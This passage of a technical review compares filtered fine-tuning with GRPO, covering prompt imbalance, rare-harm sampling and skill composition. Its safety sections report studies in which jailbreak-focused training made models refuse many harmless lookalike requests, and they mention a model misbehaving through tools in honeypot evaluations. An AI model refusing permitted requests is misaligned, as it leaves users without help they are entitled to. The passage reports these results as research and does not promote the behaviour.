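| Filtered, one round, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Filtered, three rounds, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
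| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, reward for format only, mixed | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward, mixed | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points of greedy accuracy on every prompt set. Before any training, Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would give filtered fine-tuning most of GRPO's advantage, but the curated set did 2.7 points worse than the mixed one. That difference is doubtful, since running the same model on another machine could change its test accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points separating the two methods on the curated prompts, or about 30%, and this gain is doubtful for the same reason.

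The gap was widest on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the single-round models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. One possible reason is that the filtered data contained few answers to hard prompts. These prompts made up a third of the mixed set but yielded only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers, about 7%, and five of the 100 prompts yielded none. Under the accept-all rule, each prompt's share of the data is proportional to its acceptance rate, so the model trains mostly on problems it can already solve.

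The comparison favored filtered fine-tuning in some ways. Its settings were tuned over 27 trial runs, while GRPO used one published recipe unchanged. GRPO's answers were also longer, and more of them hit the length limit and scored zero. Even if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points. On a separate set of harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, too many for a firm conclusion.

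### Why other experiments found a smaller gap

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, had found the two methods nearly equal. Their filtered method, RAFT, draws four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, trains on the correct ones, and repeats with the updated model. An improved version, RAFT++, adjusts for the small changes in the model since it produced the samples and limits how far one update can go. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the results were as follows:

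| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Chaudhry also cites work by Samineni and colleagues in which repeated filtered fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO, although that method trained on wrong answers as well as right ones.

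The most obvious difference is how often the methods draw new samples. RAFT draws them at every iteration, while Chaudhry's single-round models made four or eight passes over one fixed set of answers from the base model. New samples also shift the balance between prompts, because a model that improves on hard problems produces more accepted answers to them, whereas in a fixed set the hard prompts keep their 7% share. The three-round experiment fits this explanation but only partly tests it, because it drew new samples three times, compared with GRPO's 300, and also had more training steps and accepted answers than the single round.

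The number of prompts matters less than it might seem. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and Chaudhry used at most 100, but Chaudhry's GRPO models improved with the same 100. A small set of prompts probably does more harm when the answers are fixed too, because the model trains on the same texts repeatedly.

The methods also weight prompts differently. Suppose a model gets one of eight attempts right on a hard prompt and seven of eight on an easy one. Filtered fine-tuning takes one example from the hard prompt and seven from the easy one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct answer to the hard prompt gets $1 - 1/8 = 7/8$, and each of the seven correct answers to the easy prompt gets $1 - 7/8 = 1/8$, for the same total of 7/8. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is the same for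 both groups. The correct answers to the two prompts therefore have equal total weight instead of being weighted one to seven, and a prompt that the model always solves gets no weight. This may be why GRPO's gains in Chaudhry's experiment were concentrated on hard problems. A cap on accepted answers per prompt, like the limit of ten in ReST-EM, would reduce the imbalance in filtered fine-tuning, but Chaudhry did not test one.

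It is harder to say how much GRPO gains from wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues took a basic reinforcement learning method, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, and added GRPO's features one at a time. Most of the improvement came from dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong. Filtered fine-tuning does this automatically, which helps to explain why RAFT came so close to GRPO. The basic method scored 24.2% on the LLaMA model, below both versions of RAFT, even though it penalises wrong answers.

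There is also evidence that wrong answers are useful in training. In the same experiments, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but it slowed down as the model's choice of tokens became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help to keep a model exploring. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers can also help in supervised fine-tuning. Training on incorrect attempts joined to correct ones, with a prompt to reflect in between, worked better than training on correct solutions alone, especially on hard problems. However, the attempts came from a teacher model.

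Developers can also combine the two methods. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses a reward-based filter to choose partly finished solutions, then runs GRPO on new continuations of them. It reports better results on programming tasks than GRPO alone. Together, the results are stronger evidence against relying on a single batch of samples from the base model than against filtering. At least in mathematics, training only on accepted answers achieves most of GRPO's improvement when the model generates new samples at every step.

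### Reliability, formatting and ability

In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98 of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but its attempts succeeded only 42.5% of the time on average, so most of the room for improvement was in reliability. Training made single attempts more successful but did not enlarge the set of problems the model could sometimes solve. Every trained model scored slightly lower than the base model when given 64 attempts, but the differences were too small to mean much with 100 problems.

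Some problems leave more room for this kind of improvement than others. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 441 hard geometry problems. The model was right 24.2% of the time on a single attempt, but it solved 68.9% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

Single-round filtering raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points but left greedy accuracy roughly unchanged. One reading is that training could not further improve the model's most likely answer and mainly made random samples resemble it more closely. Part of the change came from cleaner output, as the trained models ran into the length limit less often and the share of samples with a clearly stated answer rose from 77% to 82–85%.

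The format-only reward, given whenever the model finished with an explicit answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy by 18 points, more than any version of filtered fine-tuning did. On GSM8K, which none of the models had trained on, it raised the base model's accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%, about as high as GRPO with the real checker and above the 91% to 92% of single-round filtering. But it lowered greedy accuracy on the counting problems, where GRPO with the real checker gained 7 to 12 points. GRPO must therefore have improved something besides the format, while there is no such evidence for single-round filtering.

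Formatting may account for some of the gains in other studies too. Xiong and colleagues report no format-only control, so it is unclear from their results how much of the Qwen model's rise from 23.6% to 52.3% came from better mathematics.

ReST-EM offers somewhat better evidence of a broader improvement. After training, the largest PaLM 2 model beat its earlier version at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tried, although the lead was usually largest for a single attempt. Training also raised accuracy on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8% when they took the most common answer from 64 samples per question. If training had only made the model more consistent in its old answers, this score should have risen little. But the model may already have had some chance of solving the problems it now solves more often within a limited number of attempts, and researchers disagree about whether such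 training ever creates new abilities.

### Why checkable answers are a favourable case

In mathematics and programming, this method can use a judge that is inexpensive, consistent and nearly always right about what it checks. Safety training seldom has such a judge. *Re-ReST* (2024), which applies a similar loop to language-model agents, notes that its approach assumes reliable feedback and that such feedback is harder to get in more general uses. Of the founding experiments, ReST is the closest to safety training because its judge was a learned model. That model's scores diverged from human opinion after a single round.

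Even a perfect answer checker gives little information about how the model reached its answer. In the geometry study, a language model reviewed 195 solutions with correct final answers and rated the reasoning sound in only 12. Checks of small samples by a second model and by people almost always matched its ratings. Yue and Qu selected the solutions specially for this review, so 12 in 195 is not an estimate of how often the model that wrote them reasons soundly in general.

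Filtering by final answer lets through more bad reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. A wrong method of adding five-digit numbers almost never gives the right sum, so the checker filters out bad reasoning along with bad answers. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes/no decisions let through so much poor reasoning that they undermine the method. For this reason, *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) changes ReST to look first for sequences of actions that reliably earn a reward, and only then pick a sample to train on. Many safety decisions come down to whether to comply or refuse, so when a request is dangerous, the filter accepts a refusal triggered by an alarming word as readily as one based on the danger itself.

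GPT-2 failed at STaR because it could not produce enough correct sums. In safety training, the starting model's ability is less of an obstacle for plain refusals than it is in mathematics, because refusing takes little skill and most chat models can already do it. Careful, helpful answers to borderline requests take more skill.

Safety also requires a different standard of success. One correct answer in 64 attempts can be valuable in mathematics if a checker can pick it out, but one harmful answer in 64 may be all that someone making a dangerous request needs, since they can pick it out themselves. Suppose training raises a model's rate of safe answers to a given request to 99%. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 64 times still has a 47% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. At 99.9%, the chance is about 6%. Chaudhry's rise from 42.5% to 77.1% looks impressive on a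 mathematics benchmark, but the same gain in safe answers would barely reduce this risk.

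## Which prompts supply the training examples

When the judge rejects answers, it also changes the mix of prompts the model trains on. For example, few of Chaudhry's accepted answers came from hard prompts. The size of the shift depends on the rule for keeping samples.

Suppose developers have equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, with acceptance rates $A$ of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and draw five samples per prompt. If they keep every sample that passes (the accept-all rule), a prompt supplies $5A$ examples on average. If they want one example per prompt, at least one sample must pass, which has probability $1-(1-A)^5$. Developers who distrust a single verdict might keep a prompt only when all five samples pass, which has probability $A^5$.

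| Acceptance rate | Share of all examples under accept-all | Chance that at least one of five passes | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 41% | 0.001% |

Of the prompts that pass the strictest rule, 95% are ones the model already answers well nine times in ten, even though that rule looks the safest.

Counting examples exaggerates the problem a little, because an accepted answer changes the model more when it was unlikely. The average gradient over accepted samples is $\nabla A/A$, as shown earlier. If training could change only the log-odds of acceptance, $\log(A/(1-A))$, that gradient would equal $1-A$. The gradient from an example would then be nine times as large for a prompt with $A = 0.1$ as for one with $A = 0.9$, which exactly offsets the rarity of such examples under the accept-all rule. Under the all-five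 rule, the easy prompts would still have more than 6,000 times the total effect.

Real safety prompts are mostly easy. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with role play and similar tricks. They sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had three safety classifiers vote on every answer. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts, always gave one to 5, and sometimes gave one to the other 2,388. Under the accept-all rule, the 2,607 prompts with no harmful answers would supply a little under 60% of the training examples, and the filter would remove none of their answers.

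Even if all 64 sampled answers to a prompt are harmless, the model may still sometimes give a harmful one. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 53% chance of drawing none in 64 samples.

### When the bad behaviour is rare

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 transcripts and developers sample 10,000. The probability that the set contains no misbehaviour is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

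If a behaviour occurs in about one of every 100,000 transcripts, a set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Even a perfect judge would then have nothing to remove, and training on the set would carry no signal about the behaviour, just as with unfiltered samples. The developers would need about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

Rates this low are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with the answers graded by a language model. The table applies the paper's rates for GPT-5.4 to a set of 10,000 answers.

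| Category | Rate per 100,000 answers | Expected cases in 10,000 | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 32 | almost zero |
| Hate | 39 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.46 | 63% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.37 | 69% |

For the original GPT-5, the rate for extremism was 0.1 per 100,000 messages, so a set of 10,000 would contain no case 99% of the time. Filtering answers to everyday requests might therefore reduce fabricated facts, but it would rarely affect extremism. Training needs far more than one case, and rarity limits even measurement. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses a new model to regenerate the last answer in real conversations, and reports that this method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

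An average rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries the same tiny risk, or that one prompt in 50,000 triggers the behaviour half the time. Choosing among these prompts helps only in the second case, where developers who find the dangerous prompt can sample as many good and bad answers to it as they like. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this unevenness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each query in a small test produces the behaviour, then use the highest values to forecast the risk over up to a thousand times more queries.

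Gupta and colleagues' data show signs of the same unevenness. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. If every prompt had that refusal rate, 99.9% of prompts would have yielded at least one helpful answer in four samples. Only 91% did, so some prompts must draw refusals nearly every time. Safety developers write harmful requests and honeypots instead of sampling everyday traffic because they want to find the prompts where failures cluster.

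### Tail narrowing over repeated rounds

Repeating the process can worsen the imbalance between easy and hard prompts. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems over several rounds. Most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. The accepted solutions came mostly from easy problems, and solutions to the hardest ones almost disappeared in later rounds. They call this tail narrowing, where the tail is the set of problems the model rarely solves. Adding a reference solution for each unsolved problem raised accuracy, which supports tail narrowing as the explanation for the stalled progress, although those solutions also gave the models new information.

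Their remedy gives the model help with any problem it solves less than half the time. The hint can be the final answer, a full worked solution, a stronger model's comments on a failed attempt, or the first few steps of a worked solution. The obvious alternative is to draw many more samples without hints. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training data | Samples drawn | Training problems solved at least once | Average accuracy on three test sets |
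|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | none | n/a | 37.3% |
| Own solutions, 8 samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Same, plus up to 128 more on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Hint: final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Hint: full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Hint: stronger model's comments | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| Hint: first few steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

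Drawing five times as many samples added another 20% of the problems to the training set but raised accuracy by less than one point. The most useful hint was the one that led to the fewest solved problems, so the number of problems covered is clearly not all that matters. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown the full solution tends to skip steps, which checking the final answer doesn't catch.

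Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found the same pattern in models that reason about images. Their original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the accepted answers and the hardest almost none. Over five rounds, problems that the model always solved took up more of the data, and problems it solved once in four attempts took up less. Some of that shift reflects successful training, since a problem moves from the second group to the first when the model learns it. More worryingly, accepted answers to the hardest problems became 56.5% shorter, going from the longest of any level to the shortest.

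Guo and colleagues also tested a cap on accepted answers per prompt, which Chaudhry had not tried. The ordinary loop, with eight samples per prompt, raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score from 31.2% to 41.0%. Rebalancing the accepted answers added far less. Keeping at most four per prompt brought the average to 41.8%, and repeating answers to prompts that had few, until every prompt had equal weight, brought it to 42.8%.

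### Choosing prompts by the model's own failures

Safety developers can look for prompts that the model handles badly instead of correcting the imbalance afterwards. According to *Safety for Whom* (2026), the 2025 dataset UnsafeChain already drew on prompts that had first produced unsafe answers. Gupta and colleagues made the selection more precise by measuring what share of each prompt's 64 sampled answers was harmful. They dropped prompts whose answers were all harmful or all harmless and paired each remaining prompt with one randomly chosen accepted answer, so each counted once regardless of its acceptance rate.

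They then trained on the hardest half, about 1,200 prompts to which the 8B model had given harmful answers at least 9% of the time. For comparison, they trained on a random half of the same pool and on an equal number of plain harmless requests. Two further versions alternated the jailbreaks with harmless lookalikes, each paired with an answer in which the model had not refused. The results for the 8B model were as follows:

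| Training prompts | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

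Training on jailbreaks alone made the model much safer but much less useful, because it learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. This over-refusal was even stronger in a 3-billion-parameter model. Training it on the hardest half cut its harmful answers from 20.1% to 1.1% but raised its refusals of harmless lookalikes from 14.3% to 90.0%. The problem came from the choice of prompts, which included no harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, even though each answer in the data may have been right for its prompt.

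Mixing in the lookalike prompts undid part of the damage but also reduced the safety gain. On WildGuardMix, a second set of jailbreaks, it removed nearly all of the gain. The versions of the 8B model trained with the lookalikes produced harmful answers to 2.9% and 4.4% of those prompts, compared with 3.2% before any training.

Ranking prompts by hardness mattered less than mixing in harmless lookalikes. Without lookalikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts beat training on a random half by one point on jailbreaks. With lookalikes, the lead grew to 2.8 points, but the model also refused 19 points more of the harmless lookalikes, so choosing harder prompts mostly traded jailbreak failures for needless refusals. Both halves came from prompts that the model had already failed at least once. Gupta and colleagues did not train on all 5,000 prompts, so their results don't show how much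 removing the never-failed prompts contributed.

### Spending a fixed budget on near misses

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, study which problems to train on when the training set has a fixed size. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. Their method, GapFT, trains only on problems that the model's single greedy answer gets wrong but at least one of eight samples gets right. The comparison runs used the same number of problems and updates, but their problems were drawn either at random from all those with an accepted answer or only from those the model already solved greedily. The table gives accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning.

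| Model | Before training | Already solved | Random choice | GapFT | All accepted problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |

Across two tests and three models, GapFT beat random selection of training problems every time, by 1.6 points on average, though only one of the six differences is statistically clear on its own. Qwen gained little because it had few near misses. Only about 2% of the test problems were ones it missed at first but solved within eight samples. Training on every accepted problem worked best throughout, but it took 3 to 32 times as many problems in these LogiQA runs.

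Liu and colleagues also split each change in accuracy into errors that training corrected and correct answers that it spoiled. On Llama, GapFT corrected more errors than random choice did, but it also spoiled more correct answers. The full set did better mainly because it spoiled fewer correct answers. The harmless lookalikes had a similar role in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Prompts that a model already handles may teach it little, but they help preserve its good behaviour while training changes something else.

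It also mattered whether the model could reach the right answer at all. In another run on Llama, the researchers used the answer key to find questions the model had failed, and filled the training budget with those. For about half of them, none of the model's sampled answers had been correct. Accuracy ended 9.5 points below GapFT on LogiQA and 6.9 points below on the other test, mostly because the model got questions wrong that it used to get right.

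There are two reasons for caution in applying this to safety. First, with four options per question, guessing would find the right one within eight tries 90% of the time, so a "near miss" may show little ability. In a test on MATH, where guessing rarely works, GapFT beat random selection by two points, but the result was too noisy to be conclusive. Second, the selection rule is wrong for rare harms because it drops every prompt whose greedy answer is good, even if one in twenty sampled answers is harmful. Of the prompts that Gupta and colleagues kept, 82% drew harmful answers less than 40% of the time, so GapFT's rule would probably discard most of them.

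### What prompt selection cannot repair

A prompt supplies no training example if none of its samples is accepted, however carefully it was chosen. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, reports drawing four samples per question and getting no correct answer to 31,470 questions, which could be used only in later reinforcement learning. Drawing more samples helps up to a point. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that gives harder problems progressively more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100. A hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing an acceptable answer if the acceptance rate is 0.01, but only a 1% chance if it is 0.0001.

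Gupta and colleagues lost only 5 of their 5,000 jailbreaks in this way, because Llama 3 already refuses most of them. More compliant models may produce few acceptable refusals, which is why Lee and colleagues add their instruction to refuse. Gupta and colleagues lost more of the harmless lookalikes, about 9%, because the model refused them all four times. Those prompts are the clearest cases of over-refusal, but the model was not trained on any answers to them. For jailbreaks that always succeed, Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write a safe answer and the target model rephrase it, which would no longer be pure self-distillation.

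Situations missing from the prompt set are harder to notice because they don't show up as low acceptance rates. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely caused the model's misbehaviour in honeypot evaluations, where it acts through tools. Ranking the chat prompts by difficulty would not have produced the missing scenarios. Prompts from real conversations cover everyday use better, but Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal problems that arise from a new model's added capabilities.

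## Whether the method can produce behaviour the model lacked

A prompt with no accepted samples adds nothing to the training data. The broader conclusion that filtered fine-tuning can only produce more of what the model already does combines two true claims with a disputed one.

The judge can never select an answer with zero probability, but this rarely matters because language models give almost nothing zero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, and therefore every finite text too. Real zeros come mostly from the sampling software, which often ignores unlikely tokens. If it considers only the five most likely tokens at each step, an answer that needs the sixth at any step will never appear.

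An answer too rare to turn up among $N$ samples gets no direct reinforcement. If acceptable answers to a prompt have a combined probability of $s$, the probability that none of the $N$ samples is acceptable is $(1-s)^N$, which is 98% for $s = 0.001$ and $N = 16$. This calculation applies only to one prompt in one round, and training on other prompts may have raised $s$ by the next round.

The disputed claim is that no new behaviour can ever result. It overlooks this spillover from other prompts.

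### A task with four steps

Suppose a task takes four steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task once in 10,000 tries on average, and 16 samples have only a 0.16% chance of containing a success. Prompts that need just one of the steps are much easier to learn from, since 16 samples contain a correct answer 81% of the time. If training on those prompts raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes the whole task $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time.

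Each step is now nine times as likely, within the tenfold limit that filtering allows at an acceptance rate of 0.1. The complete task is now 6,561 times as likely, although the training data contained no example of it.

Whether this counts as new behaviour depends on how often the model must succeed before we say it can do the task. The model always had some chance of success. Researchers usually test for ability with pass@k, where $k$ runs from about a hundred to several thousand. At one success in 10,000, the model would fail all of 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time, so most such tests would suggest that it couldn't do the task before training but could do it routinely afterwards.

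The example assumes that a step learned alone works equally well inside a longer task, and that the model will carry out the steps in sequence. Experiments on combining skills show that both assumptions can fail.

### Evidence for amplification

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning. The limits found there probably also apply to filtered fine-tuning, which learns from a subset of the same information, but the successes may not.

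Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used PPO to train two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models were poor at it at first, but after identical training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either.

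To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on puzzle attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Reinforcement learning then raised Llama to Qwen's level. Attempts that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well, whereas placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%. So neither correct answers nor extra length explains the improvement.

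Those attempts all used Countdown, so the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, selected for the same habits and rewritten as worked questions. After reinforcement learning, this version also performed about as well as Qwen, while a version given similar text without the habits improved little. This is good causal evidence that the starting model's habits determine how much it gains from training. But it comes from one puzzle and two small models, and it doesn't show that Llama would never have developed the habits in a much longer run.

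In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly at 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could solve.

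With so many attempts, the starting model could reach correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also report that the starting model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

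The same study shows that supervised fine-tuning can give a model abilities it lacked when the answers come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored higher than its starting model at every number of attempts. Self-distillation uses the same training step, so any such limit on it must come from the source of the answers.

One reply is that the reinforcement learning runs were too short. The developers of ProRL, a set of models with 1.5 billion parameters, argue that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems it could not solve before. Wu and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 16,384 answers to each question. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On three families of puzzles, an earlier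 ProRL model kept its lead over its starting model at the largest number of attempts, so prolonged training does seem to expand what a model can solve in some areas.

Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for every model they tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will fail to solve it in 37% of tests that allow 4,096 attempts. Chance could matter at 14 billion parameters, where the counts are small (16 gains and 23 losses for one model), but it is unlikely to explain 48 gains and 175 losses. Many of the benefits came from solving problems more reliably. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after training both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

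Evidence on filtered fine-tuning itself is scarcer and mixed. Chaudhry's models solved slightly fewer problems in 64 attempts after training, while the largest PaLM 2 model in the ReST-EM experiments solved more at every number of attempts. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect losses. In their toy model, questions of the same type come in several variants. A common line of reasoning solves most variants, but some require a rare one. The model cannot tell the variants apart, so the common reasoning is accepted more often, and repeated training drives the probability of the rare reasoning towards zero. The proof covers both RAFT and reinforcement learning. Leaving out easy questions helps preserve the rare reasoning, but Bu and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models.

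### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, came close to testing the four-step example directly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 ways of transforming a string, such as removing its vowels, under meaningless names like "func_16". In this first stage, which was also filtered fine-tuning, the model saw each function's definition while answering, and the researchers removed the definitions before training it on the correct answers. The model learned something new, the meaning of each name, because the prompt had supplied it.

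In the second stage the definitions stayed hidden, and the model practised either single functions or pairs in which one function's output becomes the other's input. The table gives accuracy on functions not used in the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Repeated filtered fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
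| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model was about 90% accurate on them. If combining functions took no further skill, it would have scored 81% on two functions and 73% on three. But in most of its attempts at three functions, it ignored the combination and worked out only one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated that error, while training on pairs with the filter did not. After reinforcement learning on pairs, most of the remaining errors were mistakes in working out individual functions.

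In this experiment, extra attempts did not let the starting model catch up on hard problems. On problems that combined five functions, a model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because their starting models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, which left little to learn.

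The new skill also transferred to Countdown. Reinforcement learning on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

A shortage of correct answers is unlikely to explain the poor result for filtered fine-tuning. If all problems were equally difficult, a model with 15% accuracy would produce at least one correct answer in ten samples for about 80% of them. A better objection is that filtered fine-tuning drew new samples only once per round, while reinforcement learning drew them at every step. This difference probably also mattered in Chaudhry's comparison.

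That objection does not apply to the experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Its two methods used the same prompts, number of samples per prompt and batch size, and both kept sampling from the current model. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter. The model's output limit was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it had to merge several rules into one valid shortcut, which never appeared in its pretraining data.

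Before the second stage of training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. The model trained with filtered fine-tuning at first improved faster than the one trained with GRPO, but then levelled off. The GRPO model kept improving and solved many of the hardest problems within 16 attempts. The filtered model also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

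The researchers attribute this to how each method treats invalid steps in answers that end correctly. Suppose the model produces eight answers and the judge accepts four. An invalid shortcut appears in two of the accepted answers and three of the rejected ones. The filtered model trains on all four accepted answers in full, including the two with the shortcut. GRPO compares the shortcut's frequency in the two groups, $2/4 - 3/4 = -1/4$, and makes the shortcut less likely.

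This explanation is incomplete. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, filtering would also reduce the shortcut from five answers in eight to one in two, because accepted answers contain it less often. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods initially change the model in the same direction on average. They attribute the later gap to repeated training on small sets of accepted answers, where an invalid step can become more common by chance and is not penalised when it appears in rejected answers.

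They also repeated the GRPO half of the experiment on Qwen3-4B, using problems about simplifying logic circuits. On four sets of 40 problems too long for step-by-step solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model applied one type of shortcut that it had never needed in training, but it never used a second type with a different structure. They did not run a filtered version of this test, so the direct comparisons favouring reinforcement learning come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one far smaller model, both on artificial tasks.

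### What the combined skills depend on

Other studies of reinforcement learning also found that practising skills separately is seldom enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on isolated mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar gap on tasks about data structures. Combined practice problems help, as they did for Yuan and colleagues. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

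Developers should therefore not expect the model to reach 66% on the four-step task by practising single steps. They would probably need prompts that require two steps at once, which the untrained model gets right 1% of the time. Some practice on single steps should raise that rate, so that the judge would have examples to select.

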